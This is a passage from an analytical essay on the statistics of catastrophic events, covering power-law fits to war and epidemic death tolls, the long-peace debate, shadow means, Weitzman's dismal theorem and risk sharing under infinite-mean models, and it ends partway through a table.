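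Less extreme wars are more common, so they provide more information. Clauset classed a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which covers the deadliest quarter of the list. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and ten of those began between 1914 and 1939. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

To test whether luck could explain the difference, Clauset kept the starting years of all 95 wars and repeatedly gave each war a death toll drawn at random from the whole list. Of these simulated histories, 62% had a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, and about 11% had a burst of violence like that of 1914 to 1939.

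However, the 62% is the chance of a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years. A simpler calculation uses only the years from 1940. About a quarter of all the wars were large, so we would expect about ten large wars among the 39 in those years, and the chance of five or fewer is about 5%. That figure would be fair for testing a prediction made in 1945 that nuclear weapons would prevent large wars. But someone who noticed a quiet period and then asked whether it was unusual should use something much closer to the 62%. Gaddis named the long peace only after it had lasted forty years, so the 5% on its own exaggerates the evidence.

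Clauset also estimated how long the quiet would have to continue to be statistically unusual. If large wars kept occurring once every 12.8 years, it would take about 100 years from 2003 before 95% of simulated histories contained more large wars than the real one. With no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less. Russia's war in Ukraine is already far above the threshold for a large war.

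The same model gives a 43% chance per century of an interstate war at least as deadly as the Second World War. Simple counting gives almost the same result, since one such war in 181 years implies a chance of 42%. Clauset reports an error of one percentage point, which cannot include the uncertainty in the slope. The fitted line gives 37% when a = 0.53, but 74% if a is two standard errors lower and 14% if it is two standard errors higher.

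### Evidence that something changed

Several statisticians have looked for the date when the distribution of war sizes most likely shifted. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled all the interstate wars, not just the deadliest, and found 1950 to be the most likely date. Hjort told the University of Oslo's magazine Apollon that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the difference between the earlier and later wars was clear. Including the smaller wars gives the analysis more data, but a change among them could produce much of the result even if the largest wars did not change.

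Fagan and colleagues used a method that assumes no particular distribution and allows any number of changes. In the Correlates of War data, they found one change just before the First World War and another just after the Second, so the years between stand out as unusually violent. When they divided death tolls by world population, possible changes also appeared in 1883 and 1994. All these dates are rough, because when the researchers tested the method on simulated power-law data with a single change in the middle, only about a third of the changes it detected were within eight events of the true one.

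Their combined lists also include civil wars. These were about three times as numerous as interstate wars over the whole period since 1823, but since 1946 they have been five times as numerous, and much smaller on average. A growing share of civil wars would lower the typical death toll even if neither kind of war had changed. Clauset leaves civil wars out because they have different causes. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, includes them, arguing that there is no theoretical reason to analyse the two separately.

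The choice of list matters even more. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, points out that for the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries the interstate list includes only wars between powers that Britain or France recognised as states. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, despite the colonial conquests of those years. The paper favours Project Mars, a newer database of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. In this database, a war is conventional if organised armies fight each other directly and at least 500 people die on the battlefield, whether or not both sides are states.

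The two lists show opposite trends in how often wars began. In the Correlates of War data, interstate wars began once every 2.1 years before 1940 and once every 1.6 years afterwards. In Project Mars, the rate fell sharply after 1950, and it also fell for wars above the median size. Most of the wars found only in Project Mars took place in the nineteenth century, so leaving them out makes that century look more peaceful than it was.

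This count is the most persuasive evidence for a decline, because it doesn't depend on a handful of enormous wars. A fall in the number of wars would lower the whole F-N curve without changing its slope, and there would be fewer chances for a war to become huge. But the database covers only conventional wars, and the count is little help in predicting how far the next major war would spread.

Spagat and colleagues also offer a historical explanation, arguing that the great powers learned from the Korean War of 1950 to 1953 to fight limited wars and to stop trying to overturn each other's spheres of influence by force. That is plausible, but they assembled this history after statisticians had already picked out 1950. Fagan and colleagues had themselves warned that looking for causes to fit a date can bias the search.

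### Why an unrejected power law is weak evidence

Clauset and the political scientist Bear Braumoeller each fitted one power law to the wars up to the Second World War and another to the wars after it. Neither could reject the hypothesis that the two slopes were equal, and both took this as a sign of continuity.

The test has little chance of finding a difference. Roughly 34 of the 51 wars above the threshold came before 1945 and 17 after. With that split, the F-N exponent would have to rise from 0.5 to about 0.9 for the analyst to have a 50% chance of detecting the change. A rise that large would make wars with a million battle deaths about seven times rarer among those above the threshold. Clauset acknowledges that the small sample is probably one reason why the long peace would need another century to become statistically detectable.

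The data also don't single out a power law. A likelihood-ratio test comparing it with a log-normal on the wars above the threshold gives a statistic of about 0.3, far below the 2 needed to favour either curve. The generalised gamma, a more flexible curve, fits all 95 wars clearly better than either, although Clauset claimed a power law only for the largest 51.

These criticisms do not all apply to the same results. The simulations of the long peace drew death tolls from the list itself, so they do not depend on the power law, but the small number of wars still limits them. The shape of the curve matters much more when it is extended beyond the Second World War, because the competing curves all have to pass close to the same data for wars of that size or smaller.

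The evidence is also compatible with regional changes that cancel out. Clauset suggests that war may have become rarer among European powers but more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, leaving worldwide totals much the same. The curve would then look stable even though the process behind it had changed almost everywhere, and the balance might not last.

### Absolute deaths or shares of the population

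Part of the disagreement is over whether to measure wars by absolute deaths or by deaths relative to world population. Van Weezel analysed 570 civil and interstate wars from 1816 to 2007 and compared the share of wars above various sizes before and after each possible turning point. With absolute death tolls, the estimated probability of a decline, averaged over war sizes, never rose above 0.37. When each toll was divided by world population, the probability was above 0.66 from 1940 onwards, and 1947 was the most likely turning point. At most sizes, the share of severe wars after 1946 was about half what the earlier wars would suggest.

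The threshold of 0.66 is the one climate scientists use for "likely", so it leaves considerable room for error. The method may also understate a real change, because it compares the earlier wars with all the wars rather than with the later ones alone, which reduces the contrast.

Clauset objects that dividing war deaths by world population assumes every person adds equally to the violence, which would mean that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen deadlier. There is little evidence that war sizes grow in proportion to population. The world had about six times as many people in 2003 as in 1823, so a constant number of war deaths per year would look like a steep decline when divided by population.

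The two results are compatible, since van Weezel also found no convincing decline in absolute numbers. The relative figure is the right one for measuring an average person's risk of dying in battle, and it has probably fallen. Someone forecasting the number of deaths in a future war has to decide whether wars grow with population. If they do, the Second World War's 16.6 million battle deaths correspond to about 60 million today.

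Dividing by world population changes the apparent trend much more than the slope. It reduces the death tolls of all wars in the same period by the same factor, and that factor varies only about sixfold over two centuries, far less than the death tolls do. The same adjustment hardly changed the slope of the epidemic curve. Dividing by the population of the countries at war changes the slope much more, because the deadliest wars usually involve the most people. On this measure, which Newman used, the First World War killed 141.5 people per 10,000 and the Second 106.3. Both rank below the war between Paraguay and Bolivia of 1932 to 1935, which killed 382.4 per 10,000. This brings the world wars closer to the rest, which shortens the tail and makes the curve steeper.

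### Why published slopes for wars differ

| What the curve measures | Fitted by | Density exponent | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle deaths in interstate wars, at least 7,061 | Clauset | 1.53 | 0.53 |
| Deaths in violent events of all kinds, above about 1,000 | Richardson | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Deaths in violent events of all kinds, up to about 1,000 | Richardson | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Battle deaths as a share of population, 1816–1980 | Roberts and Turcotte | 1.4 | 0.4 |
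| Battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries at war, 1816–1980 | Newman | 1.80 | 0.80 |

The last two rows come from the same compilation of wars, by Small and Singer, but their exponents differ by 0.4. Confusing a density exponent with an F-N exponent would produce a difference of exactly 1. Roberts and Turcotte estimated how quickly the cumulative count changes from one group of wars to the next, which is a density, so their figure needs the same conversion as Newman's. If their 1.4 were already an F-N exponent, it would be further from Newman's 0.80.

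So the gap must come from the fitting. Newman used maximum likelihood above a threshold of 3 deaths per 10,000, and the stated error of 0.09 implies that about 79 of the 119 wars were above it. If a were 0.4 over that range, about 11 of those wars should have been at least as intense as the war between Paraguay and Bolivia, which was in fact the most intense on the list. With a = 0.80 we would expect between one and two. A slope of 0.4 therefore cannot describe the more intense wars. Because the curve bends downward, that slope may still describe a range that includes many milder ones. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti quote a density exponent of about 1.4 for Correlates of War data and conclude that the deadliest wars control the average. Newman's estimate supports the same conclusion much less strongly, since 0.80 is also below 1 but closer to it.

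In Richardson's two rows, the curve flattens at large death tolls, whereas the earthquake curve steepens. The steep part is mostly murders, riots and small fights, and the flatter part is wars. As with the two kinds of train accident, a single line through both would fit neither part well.

Changing the unit from wars to the attacks and battles within them can move the exponent a across the dividing value of 1. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives density exponents of about 2.5 for events within a single war and 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars, so a is about 1.5 for events and between 0.5 and 0.7 for wars. In simulations, the researchers generated events with exponents around 2.5, added them up war by war and obtained totals with roughly the observed slope. The flatter slope has to come from differences between wars, either in how many events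 they contain or in how steep their own curves are, because adding up a fixed number of similar events would not flatten the far tail. So an analyst can't use a slope measured on daily attacks to predict the size of wars.

All these figures also depend on which deaths are counted. For the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, the Correlates of War project records about 111,000 battle deaths, and only for the later part of the conflict. Fagan and colleagues give 20 million as the usual estimate of all deaths, including those from famine and disease, but other estimates range from 10 million to 70 million. If the curve included all deaths, this conflict would move from the middle of the diagram to the far right.

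Errors of this kind also affect the long-peace dispute. Spagat and colleagues note that disease killed more American military personnel than the enemy did in every war before the Second World War. Battle-death records leave out these losses, which makes older wars look too small and hides part of any decline. Better military medicine makes any decline in battle deaths larger, because soldiers who would once have died of their wounds now survive. A modern war can therefore have fewer battle deaths than an equally intense older one, or fall below the threshold of 1,000 and be left off the list. Spagat and colleagues count those saved lives as part of the decline, which is reasonable for measuring deaths but not for measuring how readily countries fight.

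### How wars become large

A curve fitted to past wars would be easier to extend if we understood why some wars grow so much larger than others. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism based on an escalation factor, which is each year's battle deaths divided by the previous year's. A three-year war with 1,000 deaths in its first year and factors of 3 and then 10 would have 3,000 deaths in the second year, 30,000 in the third and 34,000 in total.

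Their data on civil wars from 1946 to 2008 contain 1,415 such factors. The factor was exactly 1 in 44% of cases, largely because the compilers often divided a war's total evenly among its years. The other factors were about as likely to be increases as decreases and had heavy tails in both directions. The density exponent was 2.1 ± 0.1, so a is about 1.1 for the factors themselves. In any further year of fighting, a war has roughly a 10% risk of doubling in intensity and a 1% risk of becoming ten times as deadly.

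Because the factors multiply, two or three large increases in a row can turn a small war into an enormous one. If every war lasted the same number of years, repeated multiplication would tend to produce a roughly log-normal distribution of totals. Wars vary in length, which is one reason the totals can follow a different distribution.

Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year also tended to become less intense the next year, which limited their size, and the tendency grew stronger as the death toll rose. (Smaller ones tended to escalate, but mainly because the data leave out years with fewer than 25 deaths and so can't show much of a decline.) The researchers suggest that large civil wars subside because they draw on the population of a single country and rebels have trouble raising more money and recruits. Governments fighting each other can tax, conscript and bring in allies. Since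 1946, civil wars have lasted longer than interstate wars on average (3.5 years compared with 2.1) but caused fewer battle deaths (20,858 compared with 93,334).

Clauset and colleagues tested the idea by simulating civil wars. For each war, they drew a length, a first-year death toll and a series of escalation factors from the data, and the factors depended on how intense the war already was. The simulated sizes closely matched the real distribution, although the researchers had not adjusted any parameters to fit it. A version in which every year was as deadly as the first produced too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths.

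Under the same model, a war's final death toll is hard to predict when the war starts. For a hypothetical civil war beginning in 2025 in the United States, China, India or Nigeria, most simulated death tolls were between 1,000 and a million.

The evidence for interstate wars is thinner, with only 97 escalation factors from 18 wars, too few to estimate a separate distribution. The researchers found no significant difference from civil wars, so they used the civil-war factors, but only a large difference would show up in a sample of 97. They also made the first year 20 times as deadly and removed the tendency of intense wars to calm down. This version produced slightly too few of the largest wars, but a version with faster escalation fitted better.

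The article's main text describes the faster version as drawing two factors for each year, but its appendix describes drawing a single factor and squaring it. Squaring would halve the exponent of the factors' tail, from about 1.1 to 0.55, which is almost exactly the slope of the interstate curve. If the researchers did square the factor, the good fit at the far right would be due largely to how they set up the simulation. Several other versions fitted about as well, so the simulation shows that escalation can produce a curve like the historical one, but not which version of escalation did.

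The escalation factors all come from wars after 1945, yet the simulated wars resemble those since 1823. This fits the view that modern wars can still grow as large as earlier ones. But most of the factors come from civil wars, so we cannot infer from them whether nuclear-armed governments would escalate as earlier governments did. The chance of further growth must also fall at some size, because the number of people who can fight is limited. We cannot estimate that size from only 18 interstate wars.

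## Turning a fitted curve into expected deaths

To calculate expected deaths per year from a fitted F-N curve, an analyst multiplies each death toll by its frequency and adds up the results. If the line's slope is flatter than -1, the total depends mainly on the largest death toll included, and the analyst cannot get that maximum from a disaster record.

### Adding up the deaths under a line

Take a line F(N) = C × N^(-a) that starts at the fitting threshold, N_min. The yearly frequency of events that kill between N and N + dN people is the drop in F over that small step, which is aC × N^(-a-1) dN. Each of these events kills about N people, so together they cause aC × N^(-a) dN deaths a year. Adding these up from N_min to a cap, M, gives

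expected deaths per year = aC/(1 − a) × (M^(1−a) − N_min^(1−a))

At a = 1 this formula would divide by zero, and the sum is C × ln(M/N_min) instead.

A slope of -1 is important because the exponent 1 − a changes sign there. When a is below 1, the exponent is positive, so the cap term grows without limit as the cap rises, and the threshold term soon becomes negligible. At a = 0.53, doubling the cap raises the expected deaths by almost 40%. When a is above 1, the exponent is negative, so the cap term shrinks towards zero and the total approaches a value that depends on the threshold. When a is exactly 1, each tenfold increase in the cap adds the same number of expected deaths.

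We get the same result by dividing the horizontal axis into tenfold bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 deaths and 10,000 to 100,000. Events in each band are 10^a times rarer than those in the band below but ten times as deadly, so each band accounts for 10^(1−a) times as many deaths as the band below. The table shows the effect on a line that covers many bands.

| a | Deaths in a band, relative to the band below | Share of deaths in the top band | Share in the top two bands |
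|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 4.6 times | 78% | 95% |
| 0.53 | 3.0 times | 66% | 89% |
| 0.9 | 1.3 times | 21% | 37% |

The first value is the slope of Corral's straight line for epidemics, and the second is Clauset's for interstate wars. In both cases the expected deaths are tail-dominated, meaning most come from the largest possible events. At a = 0.9 the effect is much weaker, and it takes the top three bands to account for half the deaths.

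These shares are the same wherever the cap is set. With a cap of 8 billion, the top band runs from 800 million to 8 billion deaths. If a = 0.53, two-thirds of expected deaths fall in that band, although no war has killed 800 million people. This share depends only on the slope and the assumption that the line stays straight up to the cap.

### Ten accidents and three caps

The invented record of ten industrial accidents averaged 42 deaths a year over 50 years. The next table shows the expected deaths a year that different lines give for the same region. Each line passes through the observed frequency of accidents with ten or more deaths, which is 0.2 a year, or 0.18 without the deadliest accident.

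| Line | a | Cap of 10,000 | Cap of 1 million | Cap of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to all ten accidents | 0.61 | 44 | 280 | 9,700 |
| Lower end of the 95% range for a | 0.29 | 110 | 2,900 | 1.7 million |
| Upper end of the 95% range for a | 1.04 | 13 | 19 | 29 |
| Fit without the deadliest accident | 0.79 | 22 | 71 | 530 |
| For comparison | 1 | 14 | 23 | 41 |
| For comparison | 1.5 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

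At a = 1.5 the cap hardly matters, and leaving it out altogether still gives 6.0 deaths a year. At the fitted slope, raising the cap from one million to 8 billion multiplies expected deaths by about 35. Leaving out a single accident reduces the estimate for the highest cap from 9,700 deaths a year to 530.

The uncertainty in the slope affects the estimate even more. Across the slope's 95% range, expected deaths under the highest cap run from 29 to 1.7 million a year. Reporting 9,700 without this range gives a false impression of precision.

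A cap of 8 billion deaths is far too high for industrial accidents in one region. A more sensible cap is the number of people who live within reach of the worst gas release from the largest plant. Chemists and engineers can estimate this number, but the list of past accidents is almost no help.

The analyst also has to decide how to treat events that the line puts beyond the cap. The formula treats them as impossible and leaves them out. The analyst can instead count each one as killing exactly M people, on the reasoning that a disaster severe enough to kill 20 billion would kill everyone alive. Measuring the area under the F-N curve up to M does this, because the curve's height at M includes all the events beyond it. Over a long range, the second method gives 1/a times as many deaths as the first. For the ten accidents, it gives about 470 deaths a year with a cap of one million and 16,000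 with a cap of 8 billion.

### Why the average of past disasters is usually too low

Suppose the line fitted to the ten accidents were exactly right, with a cap of 8 billion deaths. Accidents that kill up to 1,500 people, the toll of the deadliest on record, would account for only 19 of the 9,700 expected deaths a year. A 50-year record would reach the true average only if accidents killed about 484,000 people in that time, which in practice would take one accident of nearly that size. The chance of that is about 1.4%, so more than 98% of 50-year records would show an average below the true one, most of them far below.

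The average is technically unbiased. Over a great many such records it would come out right, because the few with an enormous accident would overshoot by enough to make up for the rest. But an analyst has only one record, and its average is probably too low.

Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Epidemics are 98% Below Average* gives a more extreme example. A study of measles and whooping cough in the Faroe Islands from 1866 to 1970 found very flat power laws, and Hanson extends one of them to a world of ten billion people. In this model, the chance that a disease infects more than s people in a year is s^(-0.25). It infects 16 people or fewer in half of all years, and 256 or more in a quarter. The average is 42 million infections a year, but only 1.25% of years reach that number. Most of the average comes from the 0.3% of years in which everyone is infected.

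Nearly every year therefore has fewer deaths than average, and more than half of all 50-year periods would contain no year as deadly as the average. Hanson's figure of 42 million counts every epidemic above the cap as if its death toll equalled the cap. Leaving those epidemics out would reduce the figure to 10.5 million, because a is a quarter. The example is an illustration, not a forecast, because it extends a pattern from a few small islands to the whole world.

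The problem persists when a is only modestly above 1. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) divides the mean into a visible part, from events up to the largest in the sample, and a hidden part, from larger events. For a power law and a sample of 100 events, we find that the hidden part is on average 63% of the mean when a = 1.1 and 19% when a = 1.5. Taleb and colleagues report that with a = 1.13, it would take about 10^14 observations to estimate the mean as reliably as 30 observations do for a bell curve.

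A log-normal has a finite mean even without a cap, but if it is wide enough, its sample averages are misleading in the same way. Taleb and colleagues give an example in which 85% of observations fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of it. Corral encountered this problem when estimating how many people an epidemic would kill once it had killed a million. The historical epidemics that passed a million deaths averaged about 20 million. The fitted log-normal implies a mean of more than 100 million for such epidemics, yet most records simulated from it had averages close to the historical one.

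### The shadow mean

The average of past events usually leaves out the largest possible ones, so Cirillo and Taleb propose calculating the mean from the fitted tail instead. They call the result a shadow mean because it accounts for possible events missing from the data.

They first have to reconcile a curve that goes on for ever with a world that holds a limited number of people. They do this by replacing each death toll N with a transformed value,

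Z = L − M × ln((M − N)/(M − L))

where L is the smallest death toll considered and M is the cap, which they set at the world's population of 7.7 billion. For small tolls the transformation changes almost nothing. The Black Death goes from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. Near the cap it stretches the scale enormously, so that an epidemic killing half the world's population becomes 5.3 billion, one killing 99% becomes 35 billion, and one killing everyone becomes infinite. They then fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the transformed values, which have no upper limit, and convert the fitted curve back to real deaths to calculate its mean.

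For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, Cirillo and Taleb report a shadow mean of 20.1 million, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million. Combining this with the smaller epidemics, they put the mean for the whole list at 7 million instead of 4.9 million.

Their parameters imply a much larger gap between the shadow mean and the sample mean. With the tail index and scale they fitted above the threshold, their formula gives a shadow mean of about 57 million. It gives 20.1 million only with a smaller scale, which they derive for the whole list. The 20.1 million therefore seems to be the mean for all 72 epidemics, and the sample mean to compare it with is 4.9 million. On either comparison, the shadow mean is about four times the sample mean, not one and a half times.

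That corrected figure is still very uncertain. With the scale held fixed, lowering the tail index by one standard error reduces the shadow mean above the threshold to about 14 million, almost exactly the sample mean, and raising it by one standard error increases the shadow mean to about 147 million. The claim that the historical average is probably too low is well supported, but the size of the shortfall can't be estimated with any precision.

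Cirillo and Taleb (2015) had earlier applied the method to wars in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. They compiled 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015 with more than 3,000 deaths each, and scaled every toll up to today's population. Above a threshold of 145,000 deaths, the sample mean was 17.7 million and the shadow mean was 36.9 million, about twice as high. The ratio ranged from 2.9 with a threshold of 50,000 to 1.85 with a threshold of one million.

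The better-known claim that the historical average understates the true mean for wars by at least a factor of three comes from a version of this analysis in Taleb's book, where the ratios run from 3.3 to 3.8. One likely reason for the difference is the slope, a, which is 0.53 in the book's fit and 0.63 in the 2015 paper's. A change of 0.1 is small by the standards of this field, but it accounts for much of the increase from a factor of two to a factor of three or more.

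### How much the cap matters

Cirillo and Taleb tested the cap for wars by raising it from 7.2 billion to 9 billion, which increased the shadow mean from 36.9 million to 40.4 million. They concluded that their results do not depend on the exact cap as long as it is between 6 and 9 billion.

The test is reasonable, but it assumes that a war could kill everyone on Earth. The largest share of the world's population killed by any conflict in the data was 19%, in China's Three Kingdoms wars. If no war could kill a larger share than that, the cap would be about 1.4 billion deaths and the shadow mean would fall by nearly half, to little more than the sample mean. Almost all of the gap between the two means therefore comes from wars that would kill a larger share of the population than any war in 2,000 years.

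Cirillo and Taleb defend the high cap by arguing that modern weapons and transport could carry a war everywhere, whereas a war between Romans and their neighbours could not reach Australia or the Americas. This is a reasonable argument about technology and geography, but the same changes make it doubtful that a slope fitted to ancient and medieval wars still applies, so an analyst who raises the cap because of them also needs to justify keeping the slope.

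The mean also depends on how the curve approaches the cap, as Corral has stressed. For the 25 large epidemics, leaving out every event beyond 7.7 billion deaths gives a mean of about 39 million deaths. Cirillo and Taleb's transformation gives 57 million, and counting every larger event as 7.7 billion deaths gives 64 million. The record of past epidemics is not enough to determine which is right. Corral objects that nobody can simply postulate how the tail ends. A convincing answer would have to come from biology, such as how fast a pathogen can spread before it runs out of people to infect.

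### A log-normal can be tail-dominated too

If epidemics follow a log-normal instead of a power law, whether the tail dominates expected deaths depends on how wide the log-normal is.

A log-normal has two parameters, mu and sigma, the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the death toll. The median toll is e^mu. Multiplying the frequency of each toll by the toll itself shows how expected deaths are distributed across event sizes. The result has the shape of another log-normal with the same sigma, but with mu replaced by mu + sigma². Half of the expected deaths therefore come from events with tolls above e^(mu + sigma²).

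Corral's fit to the 72 epidemics has mu = 10.43 and sigma = 3.60. The median toll is about 34,000, but half of the expected deaths come from epidemics with tolls above e^23.39, or about 14 billion, which is more than the number of people alive. Up to that point, each tenfold band of death tolls contributes more expected deaths than the band below it, as it does for a power law with exponent a below 1.

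The result is sensitive to sigma because the formula squares it. For the 50 epidemics between 1485 and 2000, Corral found mu = 11.01 and sigma = 3.13. With these values, half of the expected deaths come from epidemics that kill more than about 1.1 billion people, which is less than the world's population but many times the toll of any epidemic on the list. With the same mu and a sigma of 2, that threshold would be about 3 million, and ordinary large epidemics would account for much of the total.

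With deaths capped at 7.7 billion, we can compare the two competing curves. The table gives the mean deaths per epidemic among epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths.

| Curve | Larger epidemics left out | Larger epidemics counted as 7.7 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 11 million | 14 million |
| Generalised Pareto | 14 million | 22 million |

Both curves give expected deaths of at least twice the sample mean of 4.9 million. Whether the epidemic tail is a true power law has long been disputed, but the answer changes the expected deaths by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.6, much less than a change of one standard error in the tail index does. Even under the log-normal, and leaving out epidemics that kill more than 7.7 billion people, about half of the expected deaths still come from the top band, between 770 million and 7.7 billion.

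Rejecting the power law is therefore not enough to show that the largest epidemics do not dominate expected deaths. That would require evidence that the true distribution is much narrower than the fitted one, or that something stops epidemics well short of the world's population.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A cap on deaths makes expected deaths finite, but economists usually measure welfare, and a loss of welfare can be unlimited. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that the expected loss from some catastrophes is infinite, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot be applied to them. This result is known as the dismal theorem.

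Suppose that some quantity, such as the warming caused by a given rise in carbon dioxide, follows a bell curve of unknown width, which analysts have to estimate from limited data. When they average over all the widths that the data allow, they get a Student's t distribution, which, unlike the bell curve, has power-law tails. More data make these tails thinner, but they still follow a power law with any finite amount of data.

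Weitzman then assumes that each additional degree of warming divides consumption, the quantity of goods and services people use, by the same factor. Under the welfare formula that economists commonly use, the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, and here it grows exponentially with warming. The probability of extreme warming falls only as a power law, too slowly to offset the exponential growth in loss. The product of probability and loss therefore eventually keeps rising with warming, and the expected loss, which sums these products, is infinite.

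To show that the problem might be real, Weitzman combined 22 published studies of the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide and estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would bring a 5% chance of more than 7°C of eventual warming and about a 1% chance of more than 10°C. After allowing for the gases that warming soils and permafrost might release, Weitzman raised these to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Weitzman said the estimates were wildly uncertain and not based on hard science.

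An infinite expected loss is no help in deciding how much to spend, so Weitzman made it finite by adding a parameter for how much consumption society would give up to reduce the risk of the extinction of civilisation. This parameter is similar to the value that governments place on preventing one death. The analyst supplies it, and it largely determines the expected loss, just as the cap on deaths largely determines the expected number of deaths.

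### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem is correct but applies only under limited conditions. A 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, set out those conditions more simply.

Nordhaus distinguishes weak from strong tail dominance. Suppose a city plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years and decides to keep buildings 100 metres from a fault. It then repeats the analysis for earthquakes expected once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 years and so on. Under weak tail dominance, the safe distance increases but eventually settles, whereas under strong tail dominance it goes from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000 and never settles, so there is no best policy. The dismal theorem concerns strong tail dominance. A power law with a below 1 and a cap on deaths has weak tail dominance, because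 the total settles, but only at the cap.

Nordhaus's simplified version replaces the unknown bell curve with a power law for the inverse of consumption, 1/c, which becomes very large when consumption collapses. Risk aversion, eta, sets how steeply the loss of welfare rises as consumption falls. For eta above 1, the loss grows in proportion to (1/c)^(eta − 1). If a is the exponent of the power law, defined in the same way as the F-N exponent, the expected loss is finite only when a is greater than eta − 1.

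The -1 rule for deaths is the special case with eta = 2, where the loss is proportional to the size of the event. With stronger risk aversion, even a steep curve can give an infinite loss. In Nordhaus's examples, the loss is finite with eta = 2.5 and a = 2.5 but infinite with eta = 3.5 and a = 2, although a slope of -2 would be steep enough to make expected deaths almost independent of the cap. A heavy tail alone is therefore not enough to produce the dismal result, which may occur even with a fairly thin tail if the loss rises steeply.

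Nordhaus mainly objects to the assumption that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. If it were, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid with even a one in 10^1,000,000 chance of destroying the Earth. Real societies accept very small risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive. Treating the loss as extremely large but finite is more realistic, and it removes the infinity.

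Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not include policy. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their enormous contribution to the expected loss should not affect any decision, because it would be the same whatever people did. Likewise, a calculation that puts most expected deaths near the cap does not show that spending on the largest events would save the most lives. That depends on how much the spending would reduce the probability of those events.

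Nordhaus argued that evidence from the distant past puts a secure, though fairly high, upper limit on the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. He also cited two databases of historical collapses in consumption, whose tails were too thin to produce an infinite loss. The second argument is weaker because historical collapses are another record that contains none of the events in dispute, and such records usually make the tail look thinner than it is.

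Weitzman answered the first version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). At a 2011 symposium that also included Nordhaus, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas about catastrophic uncertainty than to the technical details. That position is more defensible. The infinity depends on a particular welfare formula, but even without that formula, when past data provide little information about extreme outcomes, assumptions about those outcomes can determine the result of the whole analysis. Nordhaus largely accepted this, and concluded that tail events are sometimes extremely important even though nobody had yet found a clear case of strong tail dominance.

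### When sharing a risk makes it worse

Other researchers keep the infinite mean and ask which standard methods still work. Chen and Wang (2024) review this research in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*. They accept that real losses are bounded but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better. They write that a cap is a possible remedy but can give unstable or misleading results, for the reasons we have seen. They list published exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber-attack losses, about 0.7 for some windstorm losses and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. The exponents for earthquake losses range from 0.6 to 1.5, on both sides of 1.

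When a distribution has an infinite mean, the sample average tends to infinity as the sample grows, though it may fall for long stretches between huge events. Methods that rely on averages therefore fail, including ordinary computer simulations of the expected loss. Quantiles, such as the loss that a company will exceed in only 1% of years, remain finite and usable, but the average loss in that worst 1% of years is infinite.

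An insurer normally diversifies to reduce its risk, taking small shares of many independent risks instead of one large risk. Diversifying can instead increase the risk when the losses are independent and follow the same power law with an exponent a of 1 or less. Chen and Wang report a proof that, in this case, the diversified insurer is at least as likely as the undiversified one to lose more than any given amount.

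When a is below 1, sharing losses raises each insurer's chance of a very large loss. Suppose ten insurers each cover one region, with a = 0.53, and agree to split every loss equally. Each insurer pays only a tenth of any disaster, so a disaster must be ten times as large to cost it the same amount. Disasters that large are only 3.4 times rarer, but each insurer is exposed to ten regions instead of one, so its chance of a given very large loss is about three times as high. The factor is 10^(1−a), the same as the ratio between neighbouring bands on the F-N curve. If a were above 1, the factor would be below 1, and sharing would reduce the chance of a very large loss.

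*Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) extends the result to partial diversification, where spreading losses more evenly again makes large totals more likely. The conclusion reverses for gains, so an investor whose possible profits have an infinite mean should spread money over as many projects as possible, whatever their attitude to risk.

In *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, Chen, Embrechts and Wang show that companies trading such losses in a market would at most swap whole risks, without sharing any. If the losses have a finite mean and the companies judge risk by the average loss in the worst cases, they do share, each taking a part of every loss in proportion to its original exposure. The lack of sharing when the mean is infinite could help explain why private insurers avoid some catastrophes, although high prices and regulation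 could produce the same behaviour. *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (2026) continues the study of risk sharing with such losses.

A cap on losses also limits these results, because it makes the mean finite and the proof no longer holds for losses of every size. Sharing then protects each insurer against the worst outcome, since an insurer would lose the maximum only if all ten regions suffered the largest possible disaster at once. But sharing still makes losses far below the cap more likely, because the calculation for them is almost unchanged. Whether an insurer should share therefore depends on how large a loss would bankrupt it, relative to the cap.

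## Estimating the chance of an event larger than any on record

When an analyst extends a fitted line beyond the deadliest recorded event, any error in the slope causes an error in the estimated frequency that grows with the death toll. If the estimate of the slope a is wrong by d, the frequency is wrong by a factor of 10^d after one tenfold increase in the death toll, and by 10^(d × k) after k tenfold increases.

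| Factors of ten extrapolated (k) | d = 0.05 | d = 0.14 | d = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 2.4 times |
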